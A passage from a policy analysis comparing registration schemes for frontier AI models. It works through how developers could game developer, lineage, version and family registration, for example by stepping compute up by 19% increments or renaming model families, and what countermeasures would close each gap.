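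The family file keeps the dated record without the repetition. It requires more judgement from the developer than version registration does, because someone has to decide which parts of the old file still hold. McKernon and colleagues' family design saves more work. It would require a full submission only if a new version exceeds the family's most capable one by, for example, 20% in size, training computation, training data or a dangerous-capability score. Otherwise, the developer would report only the new version's name. The developer would also check and update its entries twice a year, and start a new family for anything it deploys more than two years after the first registration. Under this design, a developer could report only the name of a retrained snapshot of the same size, even if the snapshot refused far fewer dangerous requests.

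### How developers could game each design

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a company could avoid developer registration by dividing its research budget among legally separate firms that each spend less than the threshold. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law, and with so few firms at the frontier the attempt would be obvious. New York's revenue test includes affiliates to prevent this kind of split. A company could more easily comply while revealing little, because a statement that contains no information about its models cannot mislead anyone about them.

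Lineage registration invites developers to keep one lineage open indefinitely. Suppose that after filing for its January run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Alder spends another 0.6 × 10^26 on post-training every year. After five years, the later training adds up to

5 × 0.6 × 10^26 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP,

as much as the original run, and Alder has still filed once. It could go further by building a larger model out of the old one. *Beyond Training* cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists expanding a model and reusing its components among the ways to get frontier capabilities without a run above the threshold. The same techniques could serve either purpose. A developer that wanted to avoid a new filing would call the larger model part of the old lineage, and one that wanted to stay below the threshold would call it new and leave out the old computation.

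An age limit on lineages would deal with the first trick. The second needs strict accounting that includes the computation behind reused parts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide large parts of their work if the rules count only a single start-to-finish run, or leave out repeated computation and abandoned branches. The paper would also count the larger "teacher" models that developers use for distillation.

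The obvious way to avoid version registration is not to declare a version. A developer can change the weights behind an existing identifier, which creates a false record that hashes and outside tests might expose. Or it can combine ten changes into one release, which is legal and might even help customers, since they would face fewer changes, though each would be harder to assess. A developer could also file hundreds of trivial versions to hide an important one. If each entry takes officials 40 hours to process, 100 needless entries would occupy more than two officials for a year.

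Splitting a release works best when only large changes need a full filing. Suppose that a developer raises a model's training computation by 19% at a time under McKernon and colleagues' 20% rule. They would compare each new version with the "previously most capable" one, so the baseline could rise at every step. After four steps, the total would be

1.19^4 ≈ 2.0

times the original, without a full submission. If the authority instead compared each version with the last one that had a full submission, the second step would already be 42% above it and would require a new one.

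Renaming can also reset a baseline. If a family is whatever the developer sells under one name, Alder could launch Heron 4 as a new family and set new capability ceilings just above scores that would have exceeded the old ones. It could also put unrelated models into an old family to avoid full filings. McKernon and colleagues would counter this by holding every member to the requirements of the most capable, but their two-year limit would be slow to help. All ten releases behind deepseek-chat fit into nineteen months, so the limit alone would not have forced DeepSeek to open a second family. Defining families by pre-training run prevents both practices if the authority can check the developer's training records. Otherwise, it has to accept the developer's word for which run a version came from.
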